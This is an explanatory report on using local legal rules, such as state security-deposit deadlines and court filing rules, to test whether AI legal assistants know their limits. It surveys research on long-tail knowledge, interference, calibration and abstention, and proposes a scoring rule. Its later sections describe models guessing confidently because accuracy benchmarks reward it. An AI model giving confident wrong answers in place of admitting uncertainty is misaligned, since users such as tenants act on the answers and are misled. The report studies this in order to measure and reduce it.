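# Local legal rules as a test of whether AI legal assistants know their limits

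## How legal rules vary by place, and how AI assistants answer questions about them

An AI legal assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer questions about the law, find cases and statutes, or draft court documents. Its users include lawyers and self-represented litigants, who go to court without a lawyer. Both groups face the problem that many legal questions have different right answers in different places. Here, a jurisdiction is the country, state, city or court whose law governs a question, and a local rule is any legal requirement that differs between jurisdictions, from a state statute down to one judge's instructions. Local rules are useful for testing assistants because an assistant can accurately state one state's law to a user who lives in another, and the wording won't reveal the mistake.

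The running example is how long a landlord has to return a security deposit after the tenant moves out. The deposit is a month or two of rent that the landlord holds in case the tenant damages the home or stops paying.

### The layers of law behind one question

California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California*, written for the general public, says that a landlord has 21 days to return either the whole deposit or what remains of it with an itemized list of deductions. The deadline comes from a state statute, Civil Code section 1950.5. GovBuddy's *AB 414*, a bill tracker's copy of the version the governor approved in October 2025, shows the limit of 21 calendar days in subdivision (h)(1).

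Other states set different deadlines. New York allows 14 days, according to the statute in the New York State Senate's *Deposits made by tenants of non-rent stabilized dwelling units*. Washington allows 30, under the Washington State Legislature's *Moneys paid as deposit or security for performance by tenant*, last amended in 2023. The penalty for missing the deadline also differs. A late landlord in New York loses any right to keep part of the deposit. In Washington, a late landlord owes the full deposit and, when the tenant sues for it, generally cannot argue for keeping any of it, unless events beyond the landlord's control caused the delay.

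California's statute is unclear on that last point, but the California Supreme Court addressed it in *Granberry v. Islay Investments* (1995), where landlords had missed the deadline in good faith. The court held that they could no longer deduct money themselves and had to return the entire deposit, but that they could still claim unpaid rent, repairs and cleaning in court, where they would carry the burden of proof. Someone who read only the statute, and not the case law (past court decisions), would not learn this.

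Federal law mostly leaves private deposits to the states, but it covers some federally funded housing. For certain programs that Congress created for older people and people with disabilities, a federal regulation, eCFR's *Security deposits*, sets a limit for returning a deposit of 30 days "or shorter time if required by State or local law". This period also has a different starting point, when the tenant supplies a forwarding address or arranges to collect the refund. It would be a mistake to check only the federal rule, because in a building of this kind in California, for example, the state's shorter period applies.

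Cities can add duties. San Francisco requires landlords to pay yearly interest on deposits they have held for at least a year. The San Francisco Rent Board's *Security Deposits* puts the rate at 4.2% from March 2026 through February 2027, down from 5.0% the year before. For a $2,000 deposit with two years of interest owing in November 2026, the Rent Board calculates $100 for the first year and $84 for the second. The ordinance, available online from American Legal Publishing, requires landlords to pay any interest still owing within 14 days after a tenant leaves, while the deadline for the deposit is 21 days. The ordinance exempts units with government-subsidized rent, so only the 21-day deadline applies to them.

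If the landlord does not pay, the tenant will probably sue in small claims court, where the rules of the particular court begin to matter. A local court rule binds everyone who appears in that court. Under San Francisco Superior Court's rules, self-represented litigants who break them face sanctions, just as lawyers do. A court or a single judge can also issue a standing order, which is narrower and governs a whole class of cases in advance. State law gives small claims parties the right to present evidence at the hearing, but a form from Los Angeles Superior Court (2021) cites a standing order requiring them to exchange and submit it at least ten days before. The version from six months earlier, Los Angeles Superior Court (2020), gave a deadline of seven days, and only for people appearing by phone or video. San Mateo County Superior Court, in its instructions for Zoom hearings, requires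 exhibits on paper five business days ahead and does not accept them by email.

Individual federal judges have similar power. Barker (2024), in the *Washington University Law Review*, traces this power to the rule that a single judge may exercise a district court's judicial power in a case. The judge may regulate practice in any way consistent with federal law, the federal rules and the district's local rules, so two judges in the same courthouse can require different things of the same lawyer.

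### How a language model answers

A language model learns by predicting the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions are good. When a user asks about deposits and the model answers from memory, it produces the words that its training makes likely after such a question, rather than looking up the statute. For a much-discussed rule, those words are usually right.

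AI assistants have trouble with long-tail knowledge, facts that appear rarely in their training text, such as San Francisco's interest rate on deposits or a county's deadline for exhibits. A rule that appears more often in that text can skew the answer, an effect known as interference. The more common rule may be the majority rule, the one most jurisdictions follow, while the user lives under a minority rule. But a rule that few jurisdictions follow can also cause interference if enough is written about it, and a populous state like California probably generates more pages about its deposit rules than several small states combined.

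Lawyers would recognize this as a problem of finding the rule, which comes before reasoning with it. *LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023), a large set of tests for legal reasoning, scores "rule-recall" separately from applying a rule to facts, and notes that the relevant rule in California may differ from the one in New York. The deposit question needs almost no application, because once someone has established that the period is 14 days, they only have to count from the move-out date.

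With retrieval, the software first searches a collection of legal texts and adds the best-matching passages to the model's input, and the model then writes its answer from them. If the input includes the current section 1950.5, the model no longer depends on what it learned in training. But the search can return the wrong state's statute or an old version of the right one, and the collection may not include city ordinances. Even when the search finds the right passage, the model can misstate it.

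General chatbots and legal research products differ mainly in the sources they use. A general chatbot answers from memory or searches the open web, which contains both current statutes and out-of-date copies. A legal research product searches a maintained collection of cases and statutes, often with a citator, a service that tracks whether later courts have overturned or weakened a decision. The distinction has become less clear. Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that users can now connect several popular assistants to CourtListener, a free database of court records run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, to look up real cases. This helps with case law, but much less with questions whose answers are in a city code.

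An assistant of either kind can also abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that the answer is not known. Coverage is the share of questions it does answer. An assistant that always abstains makes no errors but is useless, so error rate and coverage are only meaningful together. An assistant can also give a scoped answer, which falls between an unqualified answer and a refusal and includes the jurisdiction, the date and what the assistant did not check. For example, it might answer that the limit is 21 days for a private rental in California under the statute as amended in 2025, and add that it did not check city ordinances.

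To hold back at the right moments, an assistant needs to be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. About nine in ten of the answers it marks as 90% certain should be correct. But an assistant can look calibrated overall and still be overconfident on long-tail questions. Suppose it answers 200 questions at 90% confidence and gets all 150 of the familiar ones right, but only 30 of the 50 long-tail ones. Its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches its confidence, but its accuracy on the long-tail questions is only 60%.

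### Four kinds of wrong answer

In this report, "hallucination" means any statement about the law, or any citation, that does not match the real law. This is broader than the common usage, which refers to invented cases. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) borrows a similar definition from earlier work by Dahl and colleagues: "a factual infidelity between an LLM's response and the controlling legal landscape". Under this definition, giving a New York tenant California's deadline is a hallucination even though the deadline is real law, because California law does not control in New York.

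Four failures fall under this heading, and they call for different checks.

| Failure | In the deposit example | Does looking up the citation catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated authority: the case, statute or quotation does not exist | An invented appeals court decision on late deposits | Yes, for cases |
| Real authority misdescribed | *Granberry* cited as saying that a late landlord loses every claim | No. Someone has to read the case |
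| Wrong-jurisdiction answer: true law, but not in the place asked about | A New York tenant told "21 days", with a correct citation to California's statute | No. Someone has to compare the source's jurisdiction with the user's |
| Outdated law | A Washington tenant told "21 days", the state's former deadline | No. Someone has to open the current code |

Fabricated authority is the best known of these errors, because courts have sanctioned lawyers for it since 2023, and it is also the easiest to catch by machine. Free Law Project's citation checker compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it cannot find. Hicks notes that the lookup confirms only that a case exists, and that checking whether the case supports the point still takes a careful read. In her table of mistakes, she pairs misstated cases with careful reading and overturned cases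 with a citator, but she includes no row for cases from the wrong jurisdiction. A sound California decision cited in a New York brief would pass the lookup and the citator, and a careful reader would object only if they also checked which state's law applies.

Curran and colleagues report a clear example of an AI model misdescribing a law it cites. They tested three leading models from late 2024 on everyday legal problems set in Los Angeles, London or Sydney, and lawyers compared each model's summary of a law with the law itself. When asked what happens if a defendant in Sydney flees before the final court date, one model said that section 176 of a New South Wales sentencing statute gives a power to issue an arrest warrant. The section exists, but it concerns offenders who ask the Supreme Court for a direction after the parole authority has revoked an order.

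Their Los Angeles example is the deposit question. The model correctly gave the deadline as 21 days and cited section 1950.5(g)(1). The lawyers found the deadline in (h)(1) and marked the citation as a minor hallucination, though "outdated" is probably more accurate. Subdivision (g) now contains a duty to photograph the unit, which takes effect on dates starting in 2025, and adding it seems to have moved the deadline from (g) to (h). In 1995, when the California Supreme Court decided *Granberry*, the deadline was in (f). A reader who follows the old citation today will find a paragraph about photographs, which is inconvenient but doesn't harm the tenant.

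Outdated web pages can do harm in Washington, where landlords now have 30 days to return a deposit. LegalFix's *Moneys paid as deposit or security for performance by tenant* (2019), a copy of the statute on a private website, gives 21 days. The University of Puget Sound's *Request for Deposit Return*, a template letter for tenants, gives 14. A tenant who sends that letter on day 15 wrongly accuses the landlord of missing the deadline. An assistant that searches the open web can find either page.

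The Washington figures also show that a tester cannot always tell from the answer alone which failure occurred. "21 days" is both Washington's old rule and California's current one. An assistant that gives this answer to a tenant in Seattle may have learned Washington's old statute, or it may have given California's rule instead of Washington's. More recent legal texts would help with the first problem, and keeping better track of the user's location would help with the second.

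### Why local rules test self-knowledge

Any obscure fact can test whether an assistant knows something. Local rules also test whether it can tell that it might not know, because they remove the usual warning signs. When a question is simply unfamiliar to a model, its answers often vary from one attempt to the next, and software can measure that variation. Curran and colleagues asked each model every question ten times and counted how often the most common response recurred word for word. The more often it recurred, the less likely it was to be a hallucination. The correlation was strong, so repetition works as a rough gauge of confidence.

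Interference could make that gauge unreliable. If California's number has crowded out Washington's, the model may answer a question about Washington with "21 days" ten times out of ten. A correlation across many mixed questions does not rule this out, since questions of this type may be a small part of the mix. A better test asks about the same facts in two jurisdictions whose laws give different results, such as a tenant leaving an apartment in Los Angeles and then in Seattle. An assistant that answers "21 days" both times with equal confidence is wrong about Seattle and has given no sign that the answer needed checking.

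## Choosing rules that a generic answer gets wrong

A local rule makes a good test when the generic answer, the one an assistant would give without knowing the local law, is wrong. An assistant that knows nothing about a state's deposit law can guess "30 days" and will often be right, because many states use that period. A model can miss a less typical rule because the rule is rare in its training text or because a more common rule interferes with it. More text about the rule would help with rarity but may not fix interference, so a tester needs to know which problem caused a wrong answer.

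### Rare facts and training text

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of training documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, such as "Dante" and "Florence" for the question of where Dante was born. They counted these documents in large public collections of training text. BLOOM-176B, one of the largest open models of the time, answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned the pair, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. The counts were rough, since about 60% of 300 documents checked by hand contained at least some information relevant to the question.

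Human annotators, who had the relevant passage in front of them, did best on the questions about rare facts, so those questions don't seem to be inherently harder. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had lost many documents, so those documents had probably caused the higher accuracy.

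Kandpal and colleagues found that when fewer than five documents mentioned the subject and the answer together, counting documents that mentioned only one of them no longer predicted accuracy. Many web pages mention Seattle and many contain "30 days", but a model learns Washington's deposit deadline from the pages that connect the two. A tester who wants to estimate how rare a rule is should therefore search for the place and the answer together. Searching several document collections adds little, because the same facts were largely common or rare across the five collections they compared.

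These were 2022 models answering trivia, and current models know far more. But *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a review of the research since, describes the same weakness. Larger models do better on average but still fail on knowledge that is infrequent, specialized or tied to a date, and a county's deadline for exhibits is all three. Curran and colleagues suggested that training text also explains why error rates differed between their three cities, but they could not check this because they had no access to the models' training data.

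### Why facts seen once set a floor on error

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue mathematically that a certain kind of model cannot avoid some errors on rare facts. The argument concerns facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, where knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help predict the next person's. The key quantity is the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once divided by the total number of training examples.

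Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements about exhibit deadlines in particular courts. Forty large courts appear in 20 statements each, and 200 small courts appear in one statement each. The singleton rate is the share of statements about courts that appear only once, which is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. The argument implies that the model will give wrong answers at least about 20% of the time. The bound uses this share of statements rather than the share of courts that appear only once, which is 200 out of 240, or 83%.

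The model may have memorized all 200 of the small courts that appear only once. Those courts matter because they indicate how many courts the text has missed. If one statement in five concerns a court that appears only once, then about one in five further statements from the same source would probably concern a court that has not appeared at all. Statisticians call this share the missing mass, and the method of estimating it goes back to Alan Turing. The model has nothing to recall about the missing courts, so if it answers questions about them anyway, it is guessing. *Innovation* (2026), a later mathematical paper, summarizes an earlier version of the result as showing that, under its assumptions, a calibrated model hallucinates at a rate roughly equal to the missing mass.

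The full bound subtracts three corrections from the singleton rate:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The bound holds with at least 99% probability. The correction involving N is very large for 1,000 statements, so the example above only illustrates the idea. For 100 million statements, the correction shrinks to about 1.5 percentage points.

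The correction involving E matters for legal tests because it is larger when a question has fewer possible wrong answers. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the correction is about half a percentage point. If a deposit deadline has only seven plausible values, six of them wrong, the correction is 2/6, or 33 percentage points. That is larger than the whole 20% floor, so the theorem guarantees nothing, because a guess can easily be right. Questions with many possible answers are better for finding out whether an assistant knows a rule, since few assistants would guess a figure like San Francisco's 4.2% interest rate by luck.

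Local rules also don't fit the assumption that facts have no pattern, because states copy each other's laws. A model that has never seen a state's deadline can give the most common one and do better than the theory predicts. Its remaining errors would probably cluster in states that follow a minority rule.

Finally, the bound applies only to base models, which have been trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could avoid these errors entirely by answering only from a fixed database and otherwise saying "I don't know". They argue that assistants still guess because most benchmarks give no credit for that response, but a legal test can be scored differently. A rule that an assistant has never seen is therefore a fair test, because the assistant can still recognize that it doesn't know the answer.

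### When the model has the rule in front of it

In *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, Doyle and Tucker (2026) found that giving a model the text of a rule does not fully solve the problem, so rarity is not the only cause. Colin Doyle teaches at Loyola Law School in Los Angeles, and Aaron Tucker works at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. They presented the study at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

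The researchers used disagreements between US states as a natural experiment. For each legal question, they took a majority rule, a minority rule and a hypothetical rule that no state has adopted. The questions covered damages, hearsay (evidence of what someone said outside court) and noncompete agreements, which restrict workers from joining a competitor. Each area had 8 to 12 fact patterns, short invented cases with clear results that depended on which rule applied. Every query combined one rule and one fact pattern with the same instruction, to act as a legal expert answering an exam question.

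Doyle and Tucker report that accuracy was highest on majority rules, lower on hypothetical rules, and lowest on minority rules. The query included the rule, so the models did not have to remember it, and a model that only applied the text should have done equally well with all three.

The result for hypothetical rules is the most informative. Training text should contain less about a rule that no state has adopted than about one that a few states have, so if unfamiliarity were the only difficulty, the hypothetical rules should have come last. Doyle and Tucker suggest that common rules interfere with the uncommon rules that contradict them. But an invented rule can contradict the majority rule too, so interference alone may not explain the ranking. Two explanations would fit it. Perhaps an obviously strange rule makes a model follow the text more closely, while a real minority rule looks enough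 like the familiar one to trigger the familiar answer. Or the invented rules may just have been easier to apply.

The sample is small, with only 24 to 36 fact patterns. In an area with ten, a single answer changes the accuracy by ten percentage points. If a model got 24 of 30 right, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 points either way. The comparison between rules is more precise than that because each rule is tested on the same facts, but an unusually difficult minority rule in one area could still account for much of the difference. The abstract gives the ranking without accuracy figures, so it can't be used to estimate how often a model will make mistakes.

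The fixed instruction is another limitation. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) found that slight changes to the format of a legal interpretation question could lead models to very different conclusions. A tester should repeat Doyle and Tucker's comparison with several wordings before relying on the size of any gap.

A similar effect appears outside law. In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, Co and Konuganti tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on a version of chess in which captures blow up neighboring pieces. They chose 200 positions where the best move in ordinary chess is a terrible one under the variant's rules. From the same positions, the models' moves reduced their winning chances by 2.1 to 4.6 times as much under the variant's rules as under ordinary rules. More reasoning reduced the problem. Some of the gap may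 come from lack of familiarity, since the variant is rarer than ordinary chess.

### Evidence that models can follow an unfamiliar rule

Newer models have done very well in an experiment that required them to choose between state laws. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) reused a case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 US federal judges. Two friends from one state have a car accident in another, and the court must decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governs the damages. In the materials, Kansas caps compensation for harms such as pain and suffering at $250,000, Nebraska has no cap, and the injured passenger has $750,000 in such losses. A Wyoming court must apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while a South Dakota court must apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which the experimenters took to be the friends' home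 state.

GPT-5 decided each of the case's eight versions 25 times and reached the expected result in all 200 decisions. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%. The judges reached the expected result 52% of the time, but Posner and Saran doubt that error explains all of the difference, because South Dakota's test arguably lets a judge choose the law of the place of the accident.

Among the older models, GPT-4.1 scored 50%, and its errors were perfectly regular. It followed South Dakota's approach every time, even when Wyoming's rule governed, so it always chose the law of the friends' home state. One of the judges wrote that South Dakota had joined the majority of courts in adopting its approach, so GPT-4.1 was applying the more common doctrine in a court that had rejected it. Posner and Saran suggest that the model may be biased toward the home state whatever the governing rule. The errors look like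 interference, and GPT-4.1 made them with the correct rule in the materials. Age alone does not explain them, since GPT-4o, another older model, scored 90%.

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, offer different evidence against the idea that models only repeat what they have memorized. They asked people and models whether someone had broken a simple rule, such as a restaurant owner's ban on dogs, meant to stop noisy pets from disturbing customers. In some cases the rule's wording conflicted with its purpose, as when a blind man enters with a guide dog or a customer brings an unruly monkey. In one experiment, the researchers wrote new versions of published cases after the models' training had ended, and the models' judgments on these still closely followed people's. Both people and models gave slightly less weight to the wording in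 the new cases, which nobody had predicted.

These findings are good evidence that models can apply a rule they are given. But Nunes and colleagues did not test for interference, because no better-known rule competes with a restaurant's ban on dogs. Posner and Saran did in effect test for it, but with one dispute and two legal approaches. They also gave their models briefs from both sides and the full text of every source the briefs cited, whereas Doyle and Tucker gave theirs a rule and a set of facts. With the best current models, interference may mostly be a problem when the user asks a short question and leaves the model to supply the rule, as a tenant asking about a deposit usually would.

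### Finding out which problem a question exposes

A tester can start by finding the generic answer, either by asking an AI assistant the question without naming a place or by looking up the majority rule in a statutory survey, a table comparing different jurisdictions' answers to the same question. If the generic answer matches the law in the place being tested, the question belongs in a control group of easy cases. If it differs, the tester should write it down before running the test, because it is the wrong answer the assistant is likely to give.

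The generic answer can change with the language of the question, so a question in Spanish may produce a different default from the same question in English. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) reports that models infer the user's jurisdiction partly from the language, and that this inference can fail even when the rest of the answer is fluent and plausible. A question meant to test knowledge of a rule should therefore name the jurisdiction.

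The tester should then ask the question twice, first without the text of the rule and then with the current text included. If the assistant is wrong the first time and right the second, it could not recall the rule, and a good search tool may help. If it gives the generic answer both times, interference from the generic rule is the likely cause, and finding the right statute will not be enough. If it gives two different wrong answers, the question may be unclear or the rule hard to apply, and a lawyer should try answering the question with the text in hand.

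Repeating the question helps separate these cases. When Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates, apparently because it had no strong candidate. In the accident case, GPT-4.1 had a strong candidate and gave the same answer every time.

Testers should write their own questions where they can. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) found that test material in training data (contamination) can inflate scores on tax-law reasoning. Doyle and Tucker recommend hypothetical rules for this reason. An invented rule works well for testing whether a model can apply a text, but testing whether it knows local law requires real rules.

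### Five kinds of rule to test

| Kind of rule | What it tests | How hard the true answer is to establish | How quickly it dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority state rule | Whether a more common rule displaces the right one | Moderate: read the statute and the cases interpreting it | Slowly; check after each legislative session |
| Recent amendment | Whether the assistant allows for changes since its training | Usually easy, apart from deciding which cases the new text covers | Quickly, because newer models learn the change |
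| City ordinance | Whether the assistant looks below state law, and admits what it hasn't seen | Hard: find the code, then check how it fits with state law | Varies; rates and fees can change every year |
| Court filing rule | Whether the assistant knows one court's procedure | Easy to read, but hard to be sure that no other order changes it | Very quickly; check on the day of the test |
| Common concept under a local name | Whether the assistant connects the user's words with the legal term | Hard: read the definitions, ideally with a second lawyer | Slowly, unless the city rewrites its code |

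Minority state rules are the best choice for detecting interference, because the tester knows in advance which wrong answer to expect. But some are widely discussed, such as California's minority rule against enforcing most noncompete agreements, which lawyers and journalists have written about for years. A less populous state with a similar rule would make a harder question. The tester should not rely on an AI product to compile the survey of state laws. When Vals AI (2025), a company that evaluates AI systems, compared AI products with lawyers on legal research, the products all did well on most kinds of question, but not on 50-state surveys.

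When a question tests a recent amendment, the expected wrong answer is the old law. Washington's change from 21 to 30 days can still catch assistants that rely on outdated web pages, but the current statute dates from 2023, so newer models may have been trained on it. Testers need to replace such questions regularly, even though the answers remain correct. Court decisions can also change the law. In 2019, after the original experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap described in Posner and Saran's materials. When they gave GPT-5 those materials and asked whether Kansas had a cap, it answered yes each time. That was correct for the experiment, but an assistant that relied on an old brief in this way would mislead a client. A tester who copies answers from a statute without checking later cases could also mistake invalid law for current law.

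City ordinances are probably the least tested part of American law. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues, 2026) notes that none of the 162 tasks in LegalBench involves them. *CLaw* (2025), a benchmark for Chinese law, covers national statutes but not local regulations. Peskoff and colleagues collected the codes of 9,239 US cities and counties, mostly from commercial websites built for reading in a browser. No official list shows where each city publishes its code. Testers can use the collection to find candidate rules, but it does not settle which rule governs, since state law may override a city's ordinance or leave the subject to the city. The team also gathered about 7,000 documents that it plans to share only with researchers who sign an agreement, so that future tests can use text that models have not trained on.

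Court filing rules change fastest. The Los Angeles deadline for small claims exhibits, for example, changed within six months. The tester has to check the court's local rules, its standing orders and any instructions from the assigned judge, and may need to call the clerk. Practice guides, which are manuals for handling a type of case in a particular jurisdiction, are a good place to start. Doyle and Tucker (2024) observe in *If You Give an LLM a Legal Practice Guide* that lawyers use these guides because lawyers, too, find detailed local questions difficult.

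Filing rules are also hard to follow, even for a model that has them. In *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025), five models were tested on the *Bluebook*, a long manual of legal citation format, and produced fully correct citations 69% to 74% of the time. Giving the rules to one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, raised its accuracy only to 77%. Newer models would probably do better, but a filing test should still require the model to produce the finished document as well as answer a question about the deadline.

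Some questions are hard because the local law uses an unfamiliar name for a familiar thing. One ordinance in Peskoff and colleagues' collection requires a permit for any "direct seller" who makes "direct sales" in the city. A resident would more likely ask about selling cookies door to door, and another city's code might use "peddler" or "solicitor". An assistant that searches for the resident's words may find nothing and conclude that no permit is necessary. The tester has to read the ordinance's definitions and exceptions to write the correct answer, because a "direct seller" in one city may not be quite the same as a "peddler" in the next. Familiar words can also mislead. A court that requires exhibits "five days" ahead may mean business days, so an assistant can quote the right number and still give the user a date that is too late.

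## Writing the questions and scoring the answers

A useful test of local rules needs questions with answers a lawyer could defend and a scoring rule that does not reward guessing. Much of the work goes into the answer key, because a tester who gets the law wrong will mark correct answers as errors.

### Establishing the true answer

The tester starts by writing a jurisdiction and a date into the question, because "How long does a landlord have to return a deposit?" has many right answers. Asking "How many days does a landlord in Buffalo, New York, have to return a deposit as of December 1, 2026?" narrows them to one. *Right Number, Wrong State?* (Feng, 2026) used questions of this form to test two models' knowledge of Medicaid, the public health insurance program for Americans with low incomes. Each question asked for one income limit in one state as of July 2025 and defined the limit exactly,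 because the same limit can appear with or without a standard five-point allowance. A question about deposits must likewise specify when the period starts and whether it is counted in calendar days.

Next, the tester finds the answer in the current official state or city code and any court decisions interpreting it. The answer key should record the exact provision and the date the tester read it, with a saved copy. A second person should then look up the answer without seeing the first person's. Feng took the answers from a federal commission's data book and compared 102 of them with a separate source. The two sources agreed on 101, and a footnote in the data book explained the one mismatch.

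The answer key should record the correct answer and the two most likely wrong ones, which are the rule most jurisdictions follow and any earlier version of the jurisdiction's own rule.

### Paired questions and other versions

A paired question asks about the same facts in two jurisdictions whose laws give different answers. Suppose a tenant moves out on March 3, 2026, the day her lease ends, and asks for the landlord's deadline to return her deposit. In Seattle the landlord has 30 days, so the answer is April 2. In Buffalo the landlord has 14 days, so the answer is March 17. An assistant that applies a generic 30-day rule gets Seattle right and Buffalo wrong. Only the place changes, so confusing facts or difficult wording can't explain the difference.

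*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) contains 385 sets of facts, each with an answer for China, one for California and one for Germany. In one set, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. Under Chinese law the contract may depend on a guardian's approval, in California the teenager may be able to cancel it, and German law may require a legal representative's consent before or after the purchase. The team wrote the facts without reference to any legal system and banned words that would reveal the jurisdiction.

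Before lawyers reviewed the questions, the team had three AI models answer them, then rejected or rewrote any question on which the models disagreed or cited the wrong law. Testers should be careful about copying this step. It catches badly written questions, but it probably also removes many that models find hard, and a test of local rules needs those most.

Each pair should come with a version that leaves out the jurisdiction, because models can infer the wrong one. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* points out that most studies of legal assistance skip this step and start from a known setting. The test should also include some questions with no settled answer. Before *Granberry* in 1995, for example, California law was probably unsettled on whether a landlord who missed the deadline in good faith could still claim for damage in court. A tester today could look for a point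 on which a state's appeals courts disagree, or a new statute that no court has interpreted.

| Version | Example | Response that counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| Less common rule | The apartment is in Buffalo | March 17 |
| Common rule, same facts | The apartment is in Seattle | April 2 |
| Jurisdiction left out | The question mentions only "the apartment" | Asks where it is, or explains that the date depends on the state |
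| No settled answer | Appeals courts in the state disagree | Explains that they disagree, with the result under each view |

### Grading the answers

Two people who know the relevant law should grade each answer independently, without knowing which assistant produced it. Yang and colleagues assigned each question to two legally trained reviewers who knew the jurisdiction, and settled disagreements by going back to the official sources. The same method works for grading answers. If the graders often disagree about answers to the same question, the question may be faulty.

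Graders need written rules for when an assistant has declined to answer, since few answers are a plain "I don't know". "I'm not certain, but probably 30 days" should count as an answer, because a tenant might act on it. "Deadlines vary, so check your state's law" should count as declining if the question named Buffalo, but as correct if the question didn't name a place. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that sorting answers into correct, incorrect and declined does not handle hedged guesses well. A tester can at least record hedged answers separately and check whether they are wrong more often than confident ones.

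Software can help with grading, but simple text matching is risky. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared automatic graders with labels agreed on by a human and an AI rater, neither of whom knew which model had written each reply. On 240 randomly chosen replies, an AI model with detailed grading instructions matched the labels 97% of the time, while a program that looked for the expected answer and set refusal phrases matched 84%. The replies were short trivia answers, so legal answers with conditions and exceptions would probably be harder for both to grade.

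### Generating questions from encoded statutes

Writing questions by hand is slow, and models can soon train on a published set. LegalBench, for example, is a fixed collection, much of it written by legal professionals, that has been public since 2023. *OpenExempt* (Servantez, Lawsky and colleagues, 2026) instead uses software to generate new questions and calculate the answers from statutes that legal experts translated into a form a computer can apply.

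The questions are about US bankruptcy law, which lets people protect some property from their creditors through exemptions. An exemption might protect up to $4,450 of a car's value. Each state has its own list of exemptions, and some forbid residents to use the federal list. The law that applies depends on where the person lived during the 730 days before filing. OpenExempt covers the federal list and those of Arizona, Illinois, Oregon, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin.

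The experts labeled each of more than 500 possessions with every exemption that could apply to it, and encoded the dollar limits and the ways exemptions interact. To make a question, the software picks some possessions, a marital status and a history of past homes. It writes the story from templates that a legal professional has checked, then searches the legally valid combinations of exemptions for the one that protects the most property. A user can change one feature at a time, such as the number of past homes, and see when a model starts to fail.

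In one example, a couple moves from Arizona to Wisconsin in September 2021 and files for bankruptcy in March 2024. Soon after the move, one of them returns to Arizona for a 28-day boating safety course. The course is a distraction because a temporary stay does not change where someone lives for legal purposes, so the couple had lived in Wisconsin for more than 730 days when they filed.

Servantez and colleagues generated 9,765 questions and tested 13 models, the newest of them from 2025. One set of questions asked only which exemption laws the person could use. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses a correct item or adds a wrong one. All six reasoning models scored at least 0.99 when the person had one past home, but between 0.69 and 0.74 when the person had four. Newer models may well do better, but the drop suggests that a model can learn several states' laws and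 still choose the wrong one when the facts are complicated. The six models' scores with four past homes are also oddly close. The models may have made the same mistake about the rule, but a tester who saw this result should also check the answer key.

Irrelevant facts lowered scores the most on the hardest task, working out the best way to protect everything the person owned. GPT-5's score fell from 0.84 to 0.53, and the score of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fell from 0.88 to 0.15. A tester could add a similar distraction to the deposit question by giving the tenant in Buffalo a landlord who lives in Seattle.

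The method works only for rules that a computer can apply without judgment. For example, Servantez and colleagues left out exemptions for property that is "reasonably necessary", and they removed references to laws outside the test. They also gave the models the text of the statutes, so OpenExempt tests whether a model can choose and apply a rule. A tester would have to leave out the text to test whether a model remembers the rule.

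Deposit deadlines would be easy to encode in the same way. The tester would enter the number of days each state allows and the event that starts the count, and a short program could then generate any number of move-out dates with their deadlines. If a state changed its law, the tester would update that state's entry and recalculate the answers.

### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy is the share of all questions that an assistant answers correctly, so declining to answer scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. A random guess among seven plausible deposit deadlines has about a one-in-seven chance of being correct, which means guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

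Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess every time, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy therefore came from declining more often, not from knowing less.

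This affects which models developers choose to release. Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and decline if the answers were inconsistent. All four made fewer errors, but their accuracy also fell. Gemini 3 Pro's dropped from 71% to 61%. A developer who chose between versions by accuracy alone would reject the one that made fewer errors.

### The threshold rule

To remove this incentive, Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a test should set a confidence threshold, t, and state it in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, at t = 0.75 it costs 3, and at t = 0.9 it costs 9. (The 2025 paper lists the cost at 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3, which is the figure in the 2026 version.)

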